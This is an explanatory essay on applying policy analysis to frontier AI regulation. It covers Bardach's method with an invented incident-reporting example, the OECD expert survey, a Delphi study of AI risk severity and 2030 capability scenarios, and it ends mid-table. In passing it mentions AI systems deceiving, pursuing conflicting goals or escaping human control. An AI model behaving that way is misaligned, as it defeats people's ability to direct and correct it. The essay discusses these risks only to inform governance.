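# Policy analysis of AI regulation for governments and AI companies

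## What policy analysis is and why frontier AI makes it hard

Policy analysis is advice to a decision-maker that compares options for dealing with a defined problem against stated criteria. The decision-maker, called the client, may be a minister, a regulator, a legislative committee or a company board. Much of the early work came from analysts in large government departments and from research organisations such as RAND, which began with cost-effectiveness studies for the US military and later moved into domestic policy. Textbook examples range from traffic congestion to prison sentences for drug dealers.

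Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have to decide, for example, whether developers should test these models before release and whether they should disclose the results. Developers mainly have to decide which safeguards a model needs before anyone outside the company can use it. Like clients in other areas of policy, both want a short account of their options and the probable consequences, but the consequences are unusually hard to predict for frontier AI.

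### The steps, with an invented example

*A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (Bardach, 2012) divides policy analysis into eight steps: defining the problem, gathering evidence, drawing up options, choosing criteria, predicting each option's outcomes, weighing the trade-offs, making a decision, and explaining it. Analysts rarely follow these steps in order. They gather evidence throughout and often redefine the problem partway through.

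Suppose a minister asks whether AI developers should report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or its use in a damaging cyberattack. The analyst starts by defining the problem. Bardach advises describing a deficit or an excess, with a number if possible, and leaving the remedy open. So the analyst writes that the government learns of too few serious incidents, because it hears of five a year and guesses that about 20 happen. "We have no reporting law" would be a poor definition because it assumes that the remedy is a law.

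The analyst next describes the baseline, which is what they expect to happen if no new policy is adopted. Bardach tells analysts always to include letting present trends continue as an option. He refuses to call this doing nothing, because elections, budgets and technology will keep changing the problem whatever the client does. In the example, developers would continue to disclose what they choose. The analyst then adds two options: a confidential report to a regulator within 15 days, and a public report within three days.

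The criteria are the standards the minister will use to compare the options. Bardach and Patashnik's *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (the seventh edition of the same handbook) lists efficiency, fairness, legality, political acceptability and administrative robustness among the common ones. Four are enough for the minister. Bardach recommends a grid with options down the side and criteria across the top, with labels that show whether higher or lower is better. All the figures below are invented.

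| Option | Maximise incidents the government learns of (out of 20 a year) | Minimise extra yearly cost to developers | Maximise ease of enforcement | Minimise risk that reports help attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: voluntary disclosure | 5 | $0 | Nothing to enforce | Low |
| Confidential report within 15 days | 14 | $4.5 million | Medium: only the regulator can spot gaps | Low |
| Public report within three days | 12 | $7 million | High: outsiders can spot gaps | High |

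To fill in such cells, an analyst can follow Bardach's advice and imagine what they would do in the other party's position. A company lawyer who knows that journalists will read the report has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly, so the public option yields 12 incidents here and the confidential one 14.

No option is best on every criterion, so the minister faces a trade-off. Compared with the baseline, confidential reporting reveals nine more incidents for an extra $4.5 million, or $500,000 each. Public reporting reveals seven more for an extra $7 million, or $1 million each. It also gives attackers more useful information, but it is easier to enforce. The analyst can recommend confidential reporting on the condition that the minister values learning of one more incident at $500,000 or more, without having to estimate that value. Bardach calls this break-even analysis.

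The analyst should also say how easily the recommendation could change. If developers told the regulator of only eight incidents, the extra three would cost $1.5 million each and the public option would look cheaper. The analyst should therefore focus on estimating the reporting rate. Bardach judges proposed research by whether its result could change the decision, and by how much better the changed decision would be.

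### Kinds of product and who supplies them

A client may receive several kinds of document on the same subject, each with a different purpose. A scientific assessment is a review by many experts of what is known, usually without policy recommendations. An assessment of incidents would cover only how often they happen and why. The grid above belongs in an options paper, which compares courses of action for a particular client and may recommend one. An impact assessment is a government's formal estimate of the effects, costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives, made later in the process, when officials have a draft rule. Advocacy starts from a preferred option and argues for it. Advocacy groups often publish interesting work, but Bardach considers their analyses generally less reliable than disinterested ones and warns analysts not to rely on them just because they are easy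 to find.

Policy analysis involves values, as advocacy does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible because every framework reflects choices about what to measure, how to weigh it and how to present it. The four columns in the table reflect such choices, and a civil liberties group would have chosen others. An options paper can state these choices explicitly so that the client can change them.

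These documents are written for people with little time. Bardach advises writers of options papers to begin with the conclusion, add an executive summary unless the paper is short, and move technical detail into appendices. He also advises against leading the reader through all eight steps, which are meant to help the analyst think. Impact assessments usually follow an official template, so someone who has read one can find the costs in another. Advocacy briefs tend to open with the demand.

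A scientific assessment can run to hundreds of pages, so it needs more signposts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, begins with a list of new developments and an executive summary. The chapters on particular risks and safeguards each open with a box of key information, so an official can get the main findings from the boxes alone. The chapter on risk management closes with the gaps in the evidence and the challenges for policymakers.

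Academic papers have different readers from policy papers. An academic paper usually addresses a gap in the literature rather than a client's question, and it needs room to explain its method and discuss earlier work. Other academics review it, often anonymously, before a journal accepts it, whereas a policy paper goes to colleagues, affected departments and, ideally, likely opponents. Deadlines differ most. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling's article on the governance of new technology, reached the journal *Research Policy* in February 2016 and appeared online in October 2017. A minister with a bill before parliament cannot wait 19 months. But Bardach thinks time pressure is probably almost as dangerous to good analysis as political bias, and perhaps more so.

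The contributor and reviewer lists in the report by Bengio and colleagues include most of the kinds of organisation that do policy analysis of AI. Government staff at the UK AI Security Institute ran much of the secretariat, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, contributed new research on scenarios. The writers came from universities, think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and evaluators (organisations that test AI models) such as Apollo Research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. Companies also have policy teams, which advise their managers and argue the company's position to governments. None of these groups has everything an analyst would want. For example, government analysts know the law and the politics but see little of what happens inside a developer,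 and the people who see more work for the developer, which has a stake in the conclusions.

### Why the method strains

The first difficulty is that evidence about frontier AI goes out of date within months. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for that model.

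The first and last scores in that climb come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, so better questions could explain some of the rise, but not most of it. The first models scored near zero, and GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored at most about three quarters on the new set even if it had missed all 12 corrected problems only because they were faulty and had solved none of the seven removed. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to a majority of the original Tier 4 problems, though GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on those than on the ones Epoch held back.

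The mathematics score shows how quickly a confident claim about what AI cannot do may become false, though it does not measure danger. In this case it took 14 months, less time than *Research Policy* needed to process one article. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. Because the baseline keeps moving, analysts need to date their projections and explain what would overturn them.

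Developers also hold much of the evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues find that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and the models themselves. But outsiders cannot easily reproduce this evidence. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, which makes independent evaluation especially valuable.

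The table in the invented example has this problem. The analyst wrote that 20 incidents happen a year and that the government hears of five. The five is a count, but the 20 is a guess about incidents that only developers could have counted, and the whole second column depends on that guess.

Some AI harms have no track record. Bardach illustrates break-even analysis with a car safety standard that costs $50 million a year and saves an estimated 25 lives, so the client only has to judge whether preventing one death is worth at least $2 million. The estimate of 25 is believable because there is a long record of car crashes. Nobody has comparable data on an AI-assisted pandemic, or on a loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's ability to direct or stop them. An analyst can still usefully tell a client that a safeguard costing $100 million a year, against a harm that would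 cost $100 billion, pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by one in a thousand. But the analyst has no past cases from which to estimate whether the safeguard lowers the probability by one in a hundred or one in a million, and experts disagree widely. The 2025 report describes the probability of loss of control as particularly contested, partly because the available evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate.

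### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Part of this predicament is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In the passage that Genus and Stirling quote, he argues that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. The cost rises for social as much as technical reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions arrange their behaviour around the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

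AI policy now frames this problem as the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues argue that early action can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's account, which has a slightly different emphasis, a regulator who acts late knows what is wrong but finds it expensive to fix. In the evidence dilemma, the harm may occur before there is proof of it, and if capabilities jump suddenly enough, there may be no period in which anyone can fix it.

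The answer to this kind of dilemma can differ from risk to risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for frontier AI developers, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when harms would be severe, though it accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It defers some other risks, arguing that mitigations are much easier to design once people know how the relevant capabilities will arise. This approach seems right, but it requires the analyst to judge how severe a harm would be, and how much time is left to prepare for it, before the evidence is available.

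Bardach's handbook suggests including "learn more" among the options and weighing it like any other. A little more study can prevent a serious mistake, but it wastes time if the client would have guessed right anyway. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) goes further and argues that regulation's first aim should be to seek evidence, because too high a standard of proof can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers how much proof a law needs.

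Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping options open and choosing technologies whose failures people can correct. An analyst could turn that advice into a criterion by adding a fifth column to the minister's table for how easily the government could reverse its decision. The confidential report would do well there, because a regulator that finds the reports useless can stop asking for them. Public reporting would do worse, because Parliament could repeal the rule but could not recall the details of an attack that a developer had already published.

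## Asking experts to rank risks and policies: the OECD survey and a 272-expert study

Analysts with no past cases to count can use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements, often as ratings or probabilities. It suits the early stage of policy analysis, when analysts decide which of many possible problems deserve attention. In 2023, the OECD asked an advisory group to score 131 risks, benefits and policies. Two years later, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks could cause within five years.

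### The OECD's expert group

Government delegates discuss AI policy at the OECD in its Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance. The Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD announced in July 2023, belongs to a network that informally advises this working party. The OECD gave the group a broad mandate to offer insights into the possible futures of AI and to equip governments to make policy for them in advance. Its subjects include milestones in advanced AI, benefits and risks over the medium to long term, and policies that could influence both. The mandate does not name a decision that any particular government had to make, so the group addressed governments in general, without a deadline set by any one of them.

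The group's three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, who is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, who headed digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery. By June 2024 it had more than 65 members, according to the OECD's summary of the group's fifth meeting. The members meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it.

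### How the survey worked

OECD staff compiled the survey items from their own research and from earlier events and roundtables. Members then suggested changes and checked the list. The resulting list had 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions (policies and other responses), according to the OECD's summary of the group's September 2023 meetings. The survey opened in August 2023.

Members scored every item from 0 to 10 for importance and actionability. Importance meant how important it was for governments to focus on the item, given the size and probability of its possible effects. A 2 meant a marginal issue, and a 10 meant the most important issue of all. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, with the next 10 to 20 years in mind. A 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful even together, and a 10 meant they were nearly certain to succeed almost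 completely.

Both definitions affect what a reader can conclude from the scores. Two members might each give a different risk a 7 for importance, one because it is likely and moderately harmful and the other because it is unlikely and disastrous, even though the two risks would need different policies. Members had to assume that political will exists when they scored actionability, which makes the scores easier to compare across countries but leaves out a constraint that a minister cannot ignore.

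The secretariat plotted each item by its two scores and divided the plot into four quadrants. It later softened three of the quadrants' names, changing "low-hanging fruit" to "policy opportunities", "dedicated attention needed" to "heightened attention needed", and "not worth it" to "not high priority". The fourth remained "nice to haves". The secretariat also calculated the variance of the answers to each item, which measures how much respondents disagreed.

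Suppose six members score two invented policies: a common international form for reporting AI incidents and a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs. If 5 is the boundary between low and high, the two policies fall in different quadrants.

| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| High importance | Heightened attention needed: the treaty (importance 6, actionability 3) | Policy opportunities: the common form (importance 6, actionability 8) |
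| Low importance | Not high priority | Nice to haves |

The two policies have the same mean importance, but the members largely agreed on the common form and split over the treaty. The six scores for the common form were 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, a variance of about 0.3. The scores for the treaty were 2, 2, 2, 10, 10 and 10, a variance of 16. Nobody on the panel thinks the treaty deserves a 6. If the OECD had invited one more sceptic in place of a supporter, the treaty's mean would have dropped to 4.7 and it would have moved to "not high priority". A similar swap would not change the common form's priority category. An analyst who sees the variance knows to ask the two camps for their reasons before advising a minister on the treaty.

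### What the members criticised

Members generally liked the survey's design, but some thought it too long for a wider audience. A respondent who answered every question gave 262 scores and may have thought less carefully about the later ones.

Some members also suspected a familiarity bias, since people tend to favour what they already know. They suggested that AI safety drew strong responses partly because it is easy to grasp, and that the same bias could explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. The members may also simply have considered the risks more important, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The members proposed writing a few visions of the future to help people think beyond familiar concepts, and the secretariat replied that later work would rely more on scenarios.

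Members also worried that governments would misread low actionability scores. They wanted the OECD to explain that a low score meant a problem was hard to act on, not that it was a low priority. Others pointed out that the survey covered little about how quickly changes would arrive, although governments can respond better to gradual change. Some wanted funding scored separately, because the actionability scale combined it with technical difficulty and all other obstacles.

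The members also asked the OECD to look further into their disagreements. One suggestion was to repeat the survey later and see who had changed their mind. Another was the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of what divides them.

### From scores to a report

At the same meetings, Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit presented a first use of the results. He had taken the top fifth of the items by importance score, about 26 of the 131, and kept those in the upper half of the actionability scale. He used these to write short descriptions of desirable and undesirable futures. For example, governments control the training and deployment of high-risk models in one desirable future, and nobody governs them in its undesirable counterpart. The group explored scenarios based on these futures in November 2023.

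This filter is reasonable if the aim is to find things governments can do soon. But it removes any item that members consider both vital and very difficult, which is the mistake they had warned readers against. It would have removed the invented treaty even if all six members had given it 10 for importance.

The September summary left out the individual scores because late responses were still changing them. By June 2024, after more research and discussion, the group listed 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, which was five fewer risks and one fewer policy option than before. The OECD credits the final list to this work as well as the survey, so the list is better read as the judgement of the group and its secretariat than as a tally of votes. Members commented on a draft of the report, and the government delegates in the working party were due to review it before publication.

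The OECD's November 2024 report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, selects ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress and higher productivity. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power, and incidents in critical systems. The policy priorities include clearer liability rules, "red lines" that AI must not cross, investment in AI safety, and adequate risk management procedures.

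The report's three lists of ten are short enough for a busy official to read, and its review of what governments already do and where gaps remain provides part of a baseline. But most of the policy priorities are too general to be options. An official who wants to draw red lines has to work out which uses to prohibit, who would enforce the ban and which useful applications it would stop. When the group discussed red lines that same month, one member raised the concern about useful applications and suggested studying the side effects of bans.

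In November 2024, the OECD reported that the group's scenarios were a key input when the OECD's Global Strategy Group discussed the future of global AI governance. This was the most direct use of the group's work that the OECD reported. It brought the work to governments' attention, though discussing the scenarios is not the same as making decisions based on them.

The group then turned to narrower projects. It contributed to a forecasting exercise that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records who need not know much about AI. Its co-chairs and the secretariat also launched a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI, alongside a survey that 166 experts from the wider OECD network answered. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but they disagreed about what should happen when someone crosses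 one. In November 2024 the members decided that their comparative advantage was in scenarios, which the OECD published in 2026. They also returned to the question of disagreement, and one expert suggested publishing the distribution of opinions instead of seeking consensus.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and later rounds let someone who misunderstood a definition correct the mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries.

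The 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments behind them, and could change their answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

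The severity scale had five levels and covered ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten show how it worked.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
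| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. An expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. That expert's probability of catastrophe is 15%, and their mean severity is 3.15 out of 5. The researchers then averaged these figures across the experts who rated the risk.

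The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", the baseline, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a detail such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing system.

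Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The next table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
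| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's conflicting goals. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. With pragmatic mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

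### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means here

On this scale, "catastrophe" covers a loss of $100 billion or a blackout across several countries, as well as a million deaths. At the $2 million per death in Bardach's car safety example, a million deaths would equal a loss of $2 trillion, or 20 times the financial threshold. The experts gave one set of probabilities for all ten kinds of harm together, so the published figures do not separate the chance of mass death from the chance of a large financial loss.

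The financial threshold may also be fairly easy to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. If an expert added up losses over the whole five years, $20 billion a year would be enough to reach the new threshold.

Raising the threshold left a gap between "severe", which still ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which begins at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that another level would have made the survey more tiring without making it much more precise. They may be right, but an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down, and the averages don't show how many chose "catastrophic".

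The risk categories also overlap, which makes the figures hard to combine. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competitive dynamics is mainly a cause of other risks on the list. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they never asked for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

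The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different panel could have put it below 10%. The researchers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and note that small changes in the scale could move a risk across it. With mitigations, the five highest figures are only one or two percentage points above 10%. If their intervals are nearly as wide as those in the table, it would be unwise to base a policy on whether the count is five or, say, three.

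Averages can hide disagreement here, as they did in the OECD survey. If eight experts out of ten give a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other two give it 85%, the mean is 21%, close to the figure for dangerous capabilities, although none of the ten gave an estimate near that. The real panel may not have been so divided, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedents, including dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

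### How far to trust the panel

The intervals in the table show how much each average depends on which experts took part, not whether the experts are right. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, but nobody can check this for catastrophes that have never happened. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

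There is some reason to think the figures are too high, though comparisons with other forecasts don't settle the matter. The researchers cite earlier work in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They add that their panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose test, since estimates of 20% and 2% would pass it, and a minister could reasonably respond to them in opposite ways. The forecasting question they cite, as Saeri and colleagues list it, also has a much lower threshold for deaths, requiring 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced far lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths.

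Recruitment could push the figures in the same direction. The team invited 826 people from its database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 of them took part. The others came through professional contacts or a public self-nomination form, which people worried about AI were probably more likely to fill in. The experts also rated only their own fields, and people who consider a risk far-fetched rarely spend years studying it. But the researchers preferred specialists to general forecasters because specialists are more likely to know how an attack or failure would happen.

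All 272 experts could also pick the three risks that worried them most, and their answers suggest that the choice of raters matters. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Both also ranked high by severity. But overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns and only 20th by severity. People outside the field may have exaggerated that risk because they see it every day, or the severity scale may not have measured what troubles them about it.

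The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. According to the researchers, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis or the reporting, and the core team declares no competing interests. Two of the paper's 188 authors list the bank as their employer. The study found that finance is among the most vulnerable sectors, which may interest the bank. Nothing in the published account suggests that the bank influenced the result, and the data are public, so a sceptical official could have someone repeat the analysis. Most of the other authors are panel members who gave their ratings anonymously but endorsed the paper's conclusions by name.

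### How the team presented it to the public

The team also wrote a web page for non-specialists, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It opens with five takeaways and offers a seven-minute overview, a narrated version of the paper, and pages for each sector, so a health official can go straight to the ratings for health care. Few policy papers make it so easy for readers to find the part that concerns them.

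The page also makes stronger claims than the survey supports. It says the experts point to three implications, including that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. Some panellists called for regulation in their comments, and many signed the paper, which makes the same argument. But the researchers did not ask the panel to compare policies, and they say in the paper that they did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost.

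The claim about "intolerable" risk also became stronger as it was repeated. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require mitigation. The MIT page refers to "most established" frameworks and drops "probably". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, states in an article heading that AI risks are far above standard thresholds. The two frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite come from US government agencies that manage dams. Engineers can estimate a dam's risk by inspecting it and studying past dam failures, whereas the AI figure is an average of opinions. It is still fair to ask why society should accept more risk from AI than from dams.

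### What a minister could learn from each

The OECD survey covers policies as well as risks, so it can help a minister decide what to put on the agenda. If a varied group of experts rates incident reporting as important and feasible, and their ratings vary little, officials have a good reason to start work on it. The scores would not show how much harm the policy would prevent, because members rated risks and solutions separately and did not estimate how much the solutions would reduce the risks. The survey also has no rating for cost.

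Unlike the OECD survey, the Delphi study has a baseline and probabilities, so it can help a minister choose which risks to investigate first. Weapons and cyberattacks would be a defensible choice because they rank near the top on both measures. The panel considered the public and other users of AI the most vulnerable, and gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for acting. Of the 227 experts who named their type of employer, only 12 worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, so the panel was largely judging other people's duties. Saeri and colleagues accept that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, which more data would not resolve.

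The two scenarios can be used to calculate a break-even budget for mitigations, but the minister would not know what to buy with it, because the panel never agreed on what the mitigations were. For dangerous capabilities, mitigations lower the chance of catastrophe by 9.5 percentage points. If a catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the world could spend up to $9.5 billion over five years on those mitigations and break even. If the panel's probabilities are ten times too high, the limit falls to $950 million. The researchers also caution that large reductions may partly reflect high starting points, since a risk at 21% can fall further than one at 12%.

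Both exercises would have been more useful to a minister if the experts had rated specific policies. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how well particular mitigations work, and forecasters have already tried something similar for safeguards against biological weapons. In the invented example, the best question for experts would be how many of the 20 yearly incidents developers would report under a confidential rule, because that number decided the recommendation. The experts could answer, read each other's reasons and answer again. If most settled near 14, the minister could proceed with some confidence. If half said 8 and half said 20, the average would still be 14, but the analyst should find out why they disagree before recommending anything.

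## Scenarios for 2030: the OECD and the UK government

Some members of the OECD's expert group had pointed out that their survey covered little about how quickly AI would change. In February 2026, the OECD addressed that question by publishing four scenarios for how capable AI systems might be by 2030. Scenarios are plausible descriptions of the future that analysts use to test policies, not predictions. The UK government published five in June, which also cover jobs, security and relations between countries.

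### How the OECD built its scenarios

Like the expert group, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) write for governments in general in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Because it is a working paper, it does not represent the OECD's official views. They reviewed the published research and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Hiroshi Ishiguro, who directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. They asked what the best systems would do reliably in 2030, where they would still fail, how much human help they would need, and what evidence there was for and against each answer.

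The team then used driver mapping, which means listing the forces that could speed up or slow down a trend. One is whether larger training runs will keep producing better models. Another is whether training in step-by-step reasoning, which works well for mathematics and coding, will help with problems whose answers are harder to check. A third is whether AI will speed up AI research itself, and the evidence on this conflicts. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks in the same time. In a different trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had helped.

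To make the scenarios comparable, Hobbs and colleagues gave each one hypothetical scores for 2030 on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. These cover nine human abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The best systems of late 2024 reached level 2 or 3 on all nine.

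Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In software engineering, this length had doubled about every seven months. The team started each scenario at 137 minutes and gave it its own rule for how the length changes from there.

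| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in 2030 | Do short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help | Do well-defined computer tasks of hours or days, with human review | Do many month-long professional tasks within limits that people set | Match or surpass people in most or all cognitive work |
| Growth in task length | Doubles once, then stops | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Doubles every seven months | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last |
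| Software task length in mid-2030 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Problem solving (2 in late 2024) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation (2 in late 2024) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Historical parallel | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Moore's law in computer chips | Cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Each day in this table represents 24 hours of work, because Hobbs and colleagues convert a month into 43,830 minutes, the length of a calendar month. A 24-day task is therefore 576 hours of human work, or 72 eight-hour working days. That is about three times as long as the five-week project an official might picture.

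The dates also depend heavily on the extrapolation rule. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the last scenario relatively arbitrary and give dates for other values. That scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The team treats the extrapolations as illustrations and bases the scenarios mainly on the literature, the drivers and the interviews.

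Each scenario has two variations in which some abilities improve more than others. In "AI as a narrow tool", a variation on "stalls", systems get better at coding and mathematics but cannot apply these gains to other work. The most extreme variation on "accelerates" is superintelligence, in which systems outperform the most capable people at most or all tasks.

The team refined the scenarios in response to a review by the Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes the paper as a contribution to the safety assessment in the second International AI Safety Report. That report's writers also commented on the OECD's work, and Bengio, who chaired the report, was one of the nine interviewees. An official who finds the scenarios in both documents should therefore count them as one analysis.

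### Why the OECD gave no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four futures because they consider the uncertainty too great and the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. The people they interviewed had little confidence in their own forecasts. Some thought superhuman systems plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

The interviewees did say what they expected, though, and their answers fitted the two middle scenarios, "slows" and "continues". This appears in the fourth chapter but not in the executive summary, which reports the experts' low confidence in their forecasts and their agreement that no scenario could be ruled out. A minister who reads only the summary would miss the interviews' most useful finding. Nine people are too few for a reliable probability, but the summary could have reported their expectations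 with that warning.

### The UK's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a more specific audience, UK government departments. The Government Office for Science, which supports policymaking across government, wants them to plan from a shared set of futures. It produced the report with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, updating scenarios that it had developed in 2023 and published in 2025.

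The method starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. In 2023 the office chose five and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff then used a technique called morphological analysis to remove the combinations that contradicted themselves or seemed implausible. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the original exercise.

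For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios and made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, bringing the total to six. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. A high score means a better outcome for security but a worse one for job displacement.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
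| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
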